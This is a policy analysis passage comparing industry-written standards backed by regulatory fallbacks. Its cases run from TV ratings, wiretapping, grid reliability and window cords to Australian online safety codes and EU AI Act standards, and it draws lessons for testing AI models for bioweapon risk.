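However, broadcasters rate their own programmes, and a strict rating can put off advertisers. A 1998 study for the Kaiser Family Foundation by Dale Kunkel and colleagues compared programmes' ratings with their content. The age ratings were reasonably accurate, but about four in five programmes with violence had no V label, and the labels for sex and language were missing even more often. Some of these omissions may reflect disagreement over how strong a scene must be to need a label. Still, a parent who set the V-chip to block only programmes labelled V would have let most violent programmes through.

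Use was also disappointing. In a 2007 Kaiser survey, about one parent in six had ever used the V-chip, although around half had used the ratings to choose programmes. An industry-dominated board oversaw the ratings. When Congress asked the FCC to examine this oversight in 2019, the agency found that the board was not accessible or transparent enough to the public and suggested random checks on ratings. More than 20 years after the industry's first proposal, the system still had no independent test of whether its labels were right.

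### Britain's anti-piracy code

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2010 had a fallback that looked much stronger, because the communications regulator Ofcom had to write a code itself if industry didn't propose a suitable one. The Act required large internet providers to send warning letters to customers whose connections copyright owners had linked to illegal file-sharing. It also required them to keep anonymous lists of repeat offenders, which copyright owners could use to decide whom to take to court. The code was to set details such as the standard of evidence and the right to appeal.

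Industry did not supply a code, so Ofcom published a draft in May 2010, less than two months after the Act passed. Under the draft, a customer who received three letters within a year could be put on a list. Two providers, BT and TalkTalk, then challenged the Act in court. They lost on the main points in April 2011 and again on appeal in March 2012, but the courts relieved providers of some of the regulatory costs the government had wanted them to share.

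Ofcom published a revised draft in June 2012. The code still needed ministers' consent, and both it and a separate order dividing the costs had to go before Parliament. Ministers withdrew the cost order in 2013 to rework it, and the expected date of the first letters slipped to 2015 or later. In 2014 the government backed a voluntary scheme instead, and Ofcom stopped work on the code. The four largest providers agreed to send educational letters, with no lists or penalties. The first letters went out in 2017, seven years after the Act.

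The lawsuit accounts for about two years of this delay. The more basic problem was that providers would have paid part of the cost of a system that mainly benefited film and music companies, and they paid nothing while the code was unfinished. Ofcom wrote the code twice but couldn't bring it into force alone, and each further approval gave opponents another opportunity to oppose it and ministers another reason to wait. By 2014 many people had moved from file-sharing to streaming, which the letters weren't designed to address, so the case for finishing the code had weakened.

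### Was a fallback enough?

The first table sets out the five parts of each arrangement. The broadcast flag and the three older deals did not begin with a legal order to negotiate, so the last column shows what the parties faced in practice.

| Case | Who had to agree, and on what | Deadline | Gain from agreeing | If they did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tape | Music and electronics industries, on copy control and royalties | None | Legal protection; royalties | Lawsuits and stalled sales |
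| Analogue video | Studios and recorder makers, on an existing system | None | Wider copy control for studios; no broader design duties for makers | Some recorders could ignore the system |
| DVD | Studios, electronics and computer companies, on encryption | None | A new market | No films on disc |
| Hollings bill | Device makers, consumer groups and copyright owners, on security for all digital devices | 12 months | A say in the rule | FCC standard |
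| Broadcast flag | Studios, electronics and computer companies, on receivers | None in law | A say in the rule | FCC rule, later struck down |
| Television ratings | The television industry, on labels the FCC would accept | 12 months | Control of the ratings | FCC recommendations |
| British code | Internet providers and copyright owners, on warning letters | Set by the Act, but extendable | A say in the code | Ofcom code, subject to further approval |

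The results look like this:

| Case | Agreed? | On time? | Used? | Achieved its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tape | Yes, once songwriters joined | No deadline; about four years | Yes, in the devices covered | Barely; copying moved to computers |
| Analogue video | Yes, before the law | No deadline | Yes, by law | Partly, for a declining format |
| DVD | Yes | Before the US launch | Yes | It brought films to market but did not stop copying |
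| Hollings bill | Never tested | Never tested | No | No |
| Broadcast flag | Only in part | No | No | No |
| Television ratings | Yes, except NBC on the letters | First version yes, accepted version no | Widely by broadcasters, little in V-chips | Partly; many labels were missing |
| British code | No | No | No | No |

Having a regulator in reserve was clearly not enough to secure agreement. The television industry reached the only agreement under a statutory deadline, although it faced one of the weakest fallbacks. Its task was easier because the parties that had to agree were mostly within the industry, labels cost little, and the industry kept control of how to apply them. British internet providers faced a regulator with a duty to act, but they had to pay for something they didn't want. Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, and political pressure alone might have produced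 the ratings just as quickly.

The failures reveal more about the fallback, because it broke down at a different point each time. Hollings could not get his bill through Congress, the FCC lacked the legal power to impose the broadcast flag, and Ofcom could write a code but not bring it into force. To avoid these problems, the bioweapon law would have to give the regulator express power over the release of models, settle who pays for testing, and let the regulator's test take effect on a fixed date without another vote or a minister's signature.

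## Wiretapping, electricity, consumer products and online safety: cases outside copyright

Laws on wiretapping, electricity, consumer products and online safety have produced many finished industry standards, whereas in most of the copyright and broadcasting cases no regulator had to judge one. These cases therefore give better evidence of what a regulator can do when an agreed measure turns out to be too weak.

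### Wiretapping: a duty with or without a standard

American police could once tap a telephone by connecting equipment to the suspect's line. Mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made that harder, and the FBI told Congress of 183 cases in which technology had kept police from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build networks that let police with legal authority intercept calls and see who is calling whom.

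The Act leaves the technical details to industry. Under the section on standards in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a carrier "shall be found to be in compliance" if it follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body. Two other clauses affect the bargaining:

- The absence of a standard does not relieve a carrier of its duties.
- If industry issues no standard, or if a government agency or any other person thinks the standard is deficient, they can ask the FCC to write one.

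Online services keep their copyright safe harbour by never agreeing on a standard technical measure. Telephone companies, by contrast, had a reason to agree on a standard under CALEA. Without one, they would still have had to make their networks tappable, but they would have had to guess what the law required and risk fines of up to $10,000 a day. Congress also authorised $500 million towards changes to older equipment, which probably eased the kind of dispute over costs that held up Britain's anti-piracy code.

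The Telecommunications Industry Association, an accredited standards body, adopted the standard J-STD-025 in late 1997, after two years of proceedings and long negotiations with the FBI. The standard specifies what information a carrier must be able to collect about a call and how to deliver it to the police.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, asked the FCC to remove two features from J-STD-025. One gave police the location of the antenna that a mobile phone used at the start and end of each call. The other delivered whole data packets, including their contents, even when police had authority to see only the addresses. The FBI and the Justice Department thought the standard did too little and asked for nine more capabilities, known as the punch list. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept everything in the standard and added six of the nine, two of them only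 in part.

Carriers and privacy groups challenged four of the additions in court. These covered digits dialled after a call connects, changes in who is on a conference call, the use of features such as call waiting, and network signals such as busy tones. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), Judge David Tatel struck down all four because the FCC had not justified them:

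- **Definition.** The FCC never explained how a busy tone or a party on hold fitted the Act's definition of information that identifies a call.
- **Cost.** Five suppliers expected to earn $916 million from implementing J-STD-025 and another $414 million from the punch list. The FCC called the extra costs "not so exorbitant" but couldn't say what would be.
- **Privacy.** Digits dialled after a call connects can include bank account and prescription numbers. The FCC's lawyer said it had approached the privacy questions "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying".

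Tatel added that Congress had given industry "the first crack" at the standard, so the FCC had to identify a deficiency before changing it. He left in place the two features that the privacy group opposed.

The ruling protected the industry standard only temporarily, because the court had objected to the FCC's reasoning and had not ruled the additions unlawful. The FCC gave new reasons and required all four additions again (FCC, 2002). That order took effect in June 2002, more than seven and a half years after the Act. The FCC's *Assistance capability requirements* (2021) still listed the industry standard as one way to comply.

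The parties therefore reached an agreement, and carriers used it. Congress had given carriers until October 1998 to comply, but the FCC postponed the deadline to June 2000 because equipment was not ready.

It is harder to tell whether the standard achieved its purpose. The Act excluded email and internet access. The FCC extended it to broadband providers in 2005, but encrypted messaging apps remain outside it. Interception systems also create a security risk. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into several carriers and copied some information covered by court-ordered police requests. The breaches don't prove a flaw in J-STD-025, but they are relevant because protecting communications was one of the Act's aims.

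The bioweapon law could start with a general duty, as CALEA does. It could forbid developers from releasing a model that would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, whether or not an agreed test exists, and then protect those who use the agreed test. Developers would want a test because without one they would have to defend their own judgement in court. They would have this incentive only if they expected the regulator to enforce the duty.

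### Electricity: the regulator can reject but not write

In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At that time, utilities followed the reliability standards of their industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), voluntarily. Congress made such standards binding in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section divides the work as follows:

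- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organisation to write the standards.
- FERC can approve a standard that is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give "due weight" to the organisation's technical expertise.
- If FERC disapproves of a standard, it must send it back and cannot rewrite it.
- FERC can order the organisation to submit a standard on a particular matter.
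- Either body can penalise companies that break an approved standard.

NERC did not have to be pushed into this. It had campaigned for mandatory standards itself, as FERC later acknowledged.

The first set of standards came quickly. According to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007), FERC chose NERC for the job in July 2006. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of NERC's 107 proposed standards in March 2007, eight months after that choice and about 19 months after the Act. It also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83, so only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, were approved without such an order.

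FERC approved the weak standards and ordered NERC to improve them, rather than holding them back until they were fixed. This gave utilities binding rules while the work continued. A provisional AI test could start the same way.

Cybersecurity standards were harder to get right. FERC approved the first eight in January 2008 but told NERC to remove wording that let companies limit their precautions according to "reasonable business judgment". Companies also decided which equipment was critical enough for the standards to cover. In 2009 NERC's security chief complained that only about a third of the companies that answered a survey had identified even one critical asset. In 2013 FERC approved a version with fixed criteria. An AI standard would have the same weakness if developers could decide which of their models were dangerous enough to test.

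How long a new standard took depended heavily on FERC's order. After gunmen damaged a substation in California in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014, about eight months after ordering it. A standard on supplier security took much longer. FERC ordered it in July 2016, NERC submitted it in September 2017, and it took effect in October 2020.

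North America has not had a blackout on the scale of the one in 2003 since, though nobody can say how much the standards contributed to that. The standards also had a serious gap in cold-weather preparation. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with guidance instead of a mandatory standard, and FERC did not use its power to order one. In February 2021 another freeze caused long blackouts in Texas, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

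### Would the electricity model work for AI?

Christopher Covino, an AI policy researcher, proposed copying this arrangement for AI in a 2024 article for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. An industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a technically competent government agency would oversee it. He suggested building on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Covino thought Congress would accept this more readily than direct regulation, and that developers might come to see it as the lesser evil. He conceded that critics would have valid concerns about self-policing, regulatory capture and lax standards, and that the grid's self-regulation had evolved over decades.

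NERC could submit 107 standards within months because it had already written them and utilities had used them. An AI body would have to invent many of its tests while learning how to enforce them.

The incentives also differ. Utilities share a grid, and a mistake by one can black out its neighbours, so each has a reason to want the others to follow strict rules. Many can also pass the cost of compliance on to customers through regulated prices. An AI developer that delays a release for testing may lose business to a rival. If one company's model caused a disaster, some other developers would share the damage to the industry's reputation, but this gives them less reason to want strict rules for each other than a shared grid gives utilities.

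Limits like those on FERC's power would also cause more trouble in AI than in electricity. Suppose the industry body submits a bioweapon test that is too easy, and the agency takes six months to reject it. If the body needs a year to write a replacement, developers gain 18 months without a binding test, and can repeat the process. Utilities had less to gain from such delays because many already followed the voluntary standards. An AI law based on section 215 should therefore let the agency impose a temporary test while the industry body redrafts its own. With that addition, the electricity model looks workable for matters on which developers largely agree, such as how to report incidents or protect a model from theft, but much less promising for deciding which models they may release.

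### Window cords: the cost of deferring to industry

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has less freedom to replace a weak standard. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the agency must rely on a voluntary standard if following that standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and companies are likely to comply substantially. To issue its own rule, the agency must find that the voluntary standard fails one of these conditions. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

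Blinds and shades with long cords can strangle small children. CPSC staff began working with the Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) on a standard in 1995, and the association published it in 1996. It required warning labels and eliminated cords that ended in loops. Of the standard's seven revisions, only the 2018 one banned long accessible cords, and only for stock products, which manufacturers make before the customer orders them. Custom products, about 44% of units sold, could still have these cords.

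Deaths continued throughout this period. The CPSC's *Corded Window Coverings; Request for Comments and Information* counted an average of about 11 reported deaths a year from 1996 to 2012. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) lists 209 strangulations and near misses from 2009 to 2021, 100 of them fatal. The table groups its yearly figures and omits 2021 because the data for that year are incomplete.

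| Period | Reported incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | 132 | 53 |
| 2015–2020 | 68 | 41 |

The WCMA argued in *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* that incidents had steadily declined under its standard. Reported incidents did fall by nearly half between these two periods, but deaths fell by only 23%. The agency learns of near misses only if someone reports them, so the number of deaths is probably the better measure. Even that number is a minimum, and the agency warns against inferring trends from it. It is also a poor measure of the 2018 revision's effect, because old blinds stay in homes for years.

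The agency found that custom products substantially complied with the standard, and that most of the products involved in incidents carried the required warning label. The problem was that the standard allowed a dangerous design and relied on parents to make it safe.

Both the industry and the regulator were slow to fix this. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2022), the manufacturers said in 2017 that they would start work on custom cords within six months of the 2018 standard's enforcement date, then missed that deadline. Consumer groups had already petitioned the agency for a mandatory rule. The agency granted the petition in October 2014 and asked for information in January 2015, but did not propose a rule for custom products until January 2022.

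The agency issued the final rule in November 2022. It required custom products to have either no operating cords or cords that were inaccessible or no longer than eight inches. The agency estimated that this would add as little as $24 to the cost of replacing a household's custom window coverings, which happens about once a decade. The manufacturers sued two days after the rule appeared.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), Judge Florence Pan upheld the finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. Even the industry's 2022 draft revision, for example, allowed retractable systems to expose 36 inches of cord. The manufacturers complained that the agency had not considered that revision in its proposed rule. Pan replied that the agency did not have to evaluate an unfinished draft, because otherwise an industry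 could stall any rule by announcing a new revision whenever the regulator was about to act.

The court still threw out the rule, for three other reasons:

- **Data.** The agency did not publish the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits, although it could have removed private details.
- **Costs.** It based its estimate of the cost to custom products largely on the prices of cheaper stock products.
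- **Timing.** It gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. At least 401 commenters and its own staff thought this too short, and the agency relied on one company that disagreed.

The ruling sent the matter back to the agency. Meanwhile, the industry's revised standard set a compliance date of 1 June 2024, according to Window + Door, a trade magazine. CPSC staff had voted against that version because it still allowed accessible cords and loops long enough to go around a child's neck. The lawsuit did not concern a separate 2022 rule that, according to the CPSC, treats hazardous cords on stock products as a substantial product hazard. The industry has controlled the standard for custom products for most of three decades.

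The agency could have avoided the mistakes that lost it the case. But it had advantages that an AI regulator would lack, including a hazard that anyone can understand and a record of 100 deaths over 13 years. A regulator that wanted to replace a weak bioweapon test might have no incidents to cite, and it would be absurd to wait for some. If the bioweapon law protects the negotiated test until a regulator proves it inadequate, a poor test could stay in force for a long time. It would be better to make the drafters show that their test works before it gives anyone protection.

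### Australia: industry has to satisfy the regulator

Section 137 of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, quoted in the eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), states Parliament's intention that bodies representing parts of the online industry "should develop codes". The Commissioner can register a code only if satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards", and may otherwise write a binding standard. Registered codes are also binding, and Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* puts the maximum penalty at A$49.5 million.

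The Commissioner asked for codes in two phases. The first covered illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and the second covered keeping children away from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages self-harm. The table combines information from the overview and the eSafety Commissioner's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*.

| Subject and services | Original deadline for drafts | Result | In force |
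|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal material: five industry sections | September 2022 | Registered June 2023 | December 2023 |
| Illegal material: search engines | September 2022 | Registered September 2023 | March 2024 |
| Illegal material: messaging, websites and file storage | September 2022 | Two codes rejected; regulator's standards registered June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Children's access: search, hosting and internet providers | December 2024 | Three codes registered June 2025 | December 2025 |
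| Children's access: social media, messaging, websites, app stores and devices | December 2024 | Six codes registered September 2025 | March 2026 |

The Commissioner extended both deadlines by about ten weeks. The search engine code was late because companies had begun adding generative AI to their search engines, and the Commissioner wanted the code to cover it.

In June 2023 the eSafety Commissioner (2023) refused to register two of the eight codes in the first phase. The two codes covered some of the most sensitive services, including private messaging and personal file storage such as Apple's iCloud. The regulator's replacement standards took effect in December 2024, a year after the first industry codes. The companies affected therefore had an extra year without new obligations, but they no longer controlled the text.

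In the second phase, the Commissioner told the industry associations in April 2025 that their drafts were probably inadequate, and gave them a month to improve them. She registered three of the revised codes in June. She held back the other six partly because their rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, did not cover companions built into messaging or social media services. Industry strengthened the drafts and she registered all six in September, so this time she didn't have to write any standards.

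The threat model would explain this improvement, since companies had just watched the regulator carry out its threat. But the second phase was also easier, because checking a user's age before showing pornography raises less difficult privacy problems than searching people's private messages and files for illegal material. Two rounds of codes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The Australian process is closer to a negotiation between industry and a regulator than to a multi-stakeholder agreement. Five industry associations wrote the second set of drafts. They held the required public consultation for a month and invited more than 250 stakeholders to comment. Parents, children's charities and privacy groups could make submissions, but the drafts did not need their agreement. The public therefore depended on the Commissioner to reject weak drafts. This arrangement avoided a holdout,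 but it would offer the public little protection if the regulator were less willing to reject weak drafts.

### What the Australian codes require of AI services

Since December 2024, the regulator's standard for websites and apps has also applied to certain services that run or distribute generative AI models. Codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 go further by requiring AI chatbots to keep users under 18 from receiving pornography, extreme violence, and material on self-harm or eating disorders. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that companion services can do this by preventing the chatbot from generating sexually explicit material at all or by checking users' ages. They must also provide suitable crisis and mental health information.

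iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* reports that, a week before the deadline, Reuters checked 50 popular text-based AI products by prompting them for restricted content, reading their policies and asking the companies. Nine products had introduced or announced age checks, and 11 filtered the content for everyone or planned to block Australian users. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps.

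That is a poor result for a binding code, but the count gives an obscure chatbot the same weight as ChatGPT. Most of the large chat assistants had started to comply, so the share of users covered was probably well above 40%. Reuters also checked before the deadline, and some companies said they planned to comply but did not explain how. The Commissioner's own report on four companion services, published the same month, is better evidence of the need for the codes than of their effect. It found that none of the services had meaningful age checks and that they relied mainly on users to state their age.

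Small companies may not have known about the rules. The associations that wrote the codes represent firms such as Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and a start-up based abroad may not have taken part in the talks. Jennifer Duxbury of the industry group DIGI, who led the drafting of the AI code, said that every service operating in Australia was responsible for understanding its obligations. The Commissioner's office said it might act against search engines and app stores that provide access to services breaking the rules. Such action could work against commercial chatbots, but it would be less effective against a model that people can download and run themselves.

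The codes could cover only the kinds of material listed in the 2021 Act, but a chatbot can also harm a child by encouraging emotional dependence. In 2026 Parliament considered a broader duty. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to cover chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). It is too early to know how companies will respond.

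### Do Not Track: no law and no fallback

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users ask websites not to track them. The signal was technically trivial, a single digit sent with each page request, but it was hard to agree on what a website had to do when it received one. From 2011, a working group of browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and others tried to settle this at the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body.

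The Federal Trade Commission had encouraged a Do Not Track signal for browsers, but no statute required anyone to agree on its meaning or gave the agency power to impose a definition. In February 2012 the main coalition of advertising groups promised to honour the signal. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send it by default. Advertisers had expected only a minority of users to turn it on, and they refused to honour a signal that users had not chosen themselves. The coalition left the working group in 2013. Advertisers lost nothing by leaving, because they could go on tracking people without a standard. The group closed in January 2019 without a final standard, citing a lack of use.

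A similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has since gained legal force in California. State privacy law lets people refuse the sale of their personal data, and the attorney general treats the signal as a valid refusal. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including that it had ignored the signal. The two signals are technically almost identical, so the legal duty is probably the main reason companies now have to take the newer one seriously.

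## European harmonised standards for high-risk AI

Like the American wiretapping law, the EU's AI Act imposes a duty and favours companies that meet it by following an agreed standard. The duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or screens job applicants, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

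### From legal requirement to presumption

EU product law has paired broad legal requirements with detailed standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For high-risk AI, the process has six steps:

1. The AI Act sets the requirements. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system.
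2. The Commission sends a request to two standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. They can refuse it.
3. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
4. The national bodies put each draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and then vote on it.
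5. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover.
6. If so, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Whoever follows it then has a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a system must show that the system breaks the law. A company can ignore the standards, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way. Providers of biometric systems have another reason to want a standard, because without one they must pay an outside body to assess their product.

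Like the American electricity regulator, the Commission can reject a standard but not rewrite it. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they advise on the law but don't draft or vote. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to withdraw it.

### A fallback the Commission may use

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which the electricity regulator cannot do. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a harmonised standard. The Commission may adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. It may do so only if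 it has not already cited a harmonised standard on the subject and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time.

The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by the time the Ombudsman asked the Commission about its power to adopt common specifications. The Commission answered that it was not planning any, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Companies could learn from guidance how the Commission reads the law, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

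Article 41 is a weak threat because the Commission doesn't have to use it, and a company that wants legal certainty might be nearly as happy with common specifications as with a standard. The original law put more pressure on companies through the duty itself, which was due to apply from August 2026 whether or not any standards existed, but this worked only as long as companies believed the date would hold.

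### Turning "appropriate" accuracy into a test

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards that ensure this level and require providers to choose, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics. Accuracy here means how well the system performs the task it was designed for. The request distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric.

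For example, a hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 9,500 would repay a loan and 500 would default. The lender can run its AI system at a strict or a lenient setting, or ignore the system and approve everyone.

| | Strict | Lenient | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused, out of 500 | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Good applicants refused, out of 9,500 | 950 | 285 | 0 |
| Correct decisions overall | 89.5% | 95.2% | 95.0% |

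Approving everyone produces a higher share of correct decisions than the strict setting, even though it catches no defaulters. A useful standard therefore has to require separate counts of the two kinds of error. Someone must still decide how to weigh them against each other, because measurement cannot settle that. Moving from the lenient to the strict setting prevents 100 bad loans and turns away another 665 people who would have repaid. This is worthwhile only if a bad loan is at least 6.65 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the lender and a refused applicant will probably disagree about whether it is.

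Averages can hide a further problem. The lenient setting wrongly refuses 3% of good applicants, but this could mean 2% of the 8,000 in one ethnic group and more than 8% of the 1,500 in another. A testable clause might therefore read like this:

*The provider shall test the system on at least 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each listed group, and shall show with 95% confidence that it wrongly refuses no more than 5% of any group.*

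The number of applicants matters because a small sample leaves the true error rate uncertain. If the system wrongly refuses 30 out of 1,000, the true rate is very likely below about 4%, so the system passes. If it wrongly refuses three out of 100, the measured rate is also 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 8%. A start-up may struggle to find 1,000 suitable cases from a small minority. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to test on old loans or approve some applicants at random.

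An engineer can check whether a system meets this clause, but there is no technical basis for choosing the 5% limit, the required confidence or the list of groups. A committee could avoid those choices with a softer clause that requires the provider to choose a suitable metric, explain the choice and publish the result. That clause would be much easier to agree on, but it would allow a lender to pass while wrongly refusing 8% of one group, as long as the lender published that figure.

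In its review checklist, the Commission asks for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. But the same accuracy standard has to cover credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices, and no single error limit would suit all of them. The Commission's standardisation request allows metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. Where the standards committee doesn't set any, the company will probably choose its own acceptable error rate, and the presumption of conformity will then cover that choice.

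The same difficulty arises in risk management. The request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. A standard can specify how to estimate the risk and record the decision, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with delivery due in April 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the Act then, and it did not enter into force until August 2024, so the committee began work without a final legal text.

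In September 2024 the standards bodies reported significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how they fitted together, and the level of detail in their technical requirements. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that reflected the final law and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, ten weeks away.

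In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told national officials that the new deadline was August 2026 and that it expected the first standards in the second half of that year (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had little or no time to use the standards before then.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which they described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026:

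- A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts.
- The working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments.
- If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.
- JTC 21 would deal with any comments from that enquiry in the next version of the standard.

The last two measures are the most troubling because a flaw found during the enquiry might remain in the published standard, with only a promise to fix it later. The electricity regulator also accepted weak standards, but it ordered specific improvements at the same time. The Commission could refuse to cite a flawed standard, though it would be under heavy pressure to accept one after so long a wait.

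Members of the committee objected. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and is close to the work, describes heated debates among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees the dispute as a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. The standards bodies called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups.

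The first finished standard apparently didn't need the shortcut. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) records that the draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026.

### Why the law has fixed dates

By then, lawmakers had given up on the original timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and common specifications. A transition period would begin once these were in place, and the rules for standalone systems would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

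Parliament and the member states dropped this link. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two fixed dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first of the old dates. The law's preamble attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also calls on the Commission to have support for companies ready in good time, to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays.

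Those two aims are also the best reasons for fixed dates. Under the original proposal, a company could not have known when its duties would begin until the Commission declared the standards ready. The people writing the standards would also have had some control over when the law applied, so a company that disliked the rules could have delayed its duties by months by slowing the committee down, though not past the final date. With fixed dates, a late standard no longer postpones the duties, and companies that want the presumption have a reason to finish the standards.

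Fixed dates have two drawbacks. Companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early. More seriously, lawmakers have already postponed the rules once because the standards were late, so companies have reason to expect that they would do it again. In the threat model, this lowers *p*, the chance that the duty will arrive on time, and weakens the pressure to agree.

The amending law also clarifies a grace period for existing products. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A company with a finished product therefore has less need of a standard than a company still developing its system.

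### The first cited standard

In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, the first standard written to support the AI Act. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was nearly 41 months after the first request and more than 17 months after the first deadline.

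EN 18286 specifies how a provider of AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as turning Article 17 of the AI Act into controls on governance, documentation and evidence over a system's whole life. The controls are written as "shall" clauses that an auditor can check. Article 17 requires, for example, written procedures for testing a system, managing its data, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents.

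The Commission found the existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable because it rested on a different idea of risk. ISO management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, so the lender in the example might list lawsuits and bad publicity as risks. Under the AI Act, the main risk in that example is that someone who would have repaid a loan can't get one.

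According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. This presumption does not cover the accuracy of the product. A lender could run an exemplary quality management system and still have to prove by other means that its credit scores are accurate enough. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC, which took part from the beginning, welcomed the standard as stronger protection against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Nobody can test that yet because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

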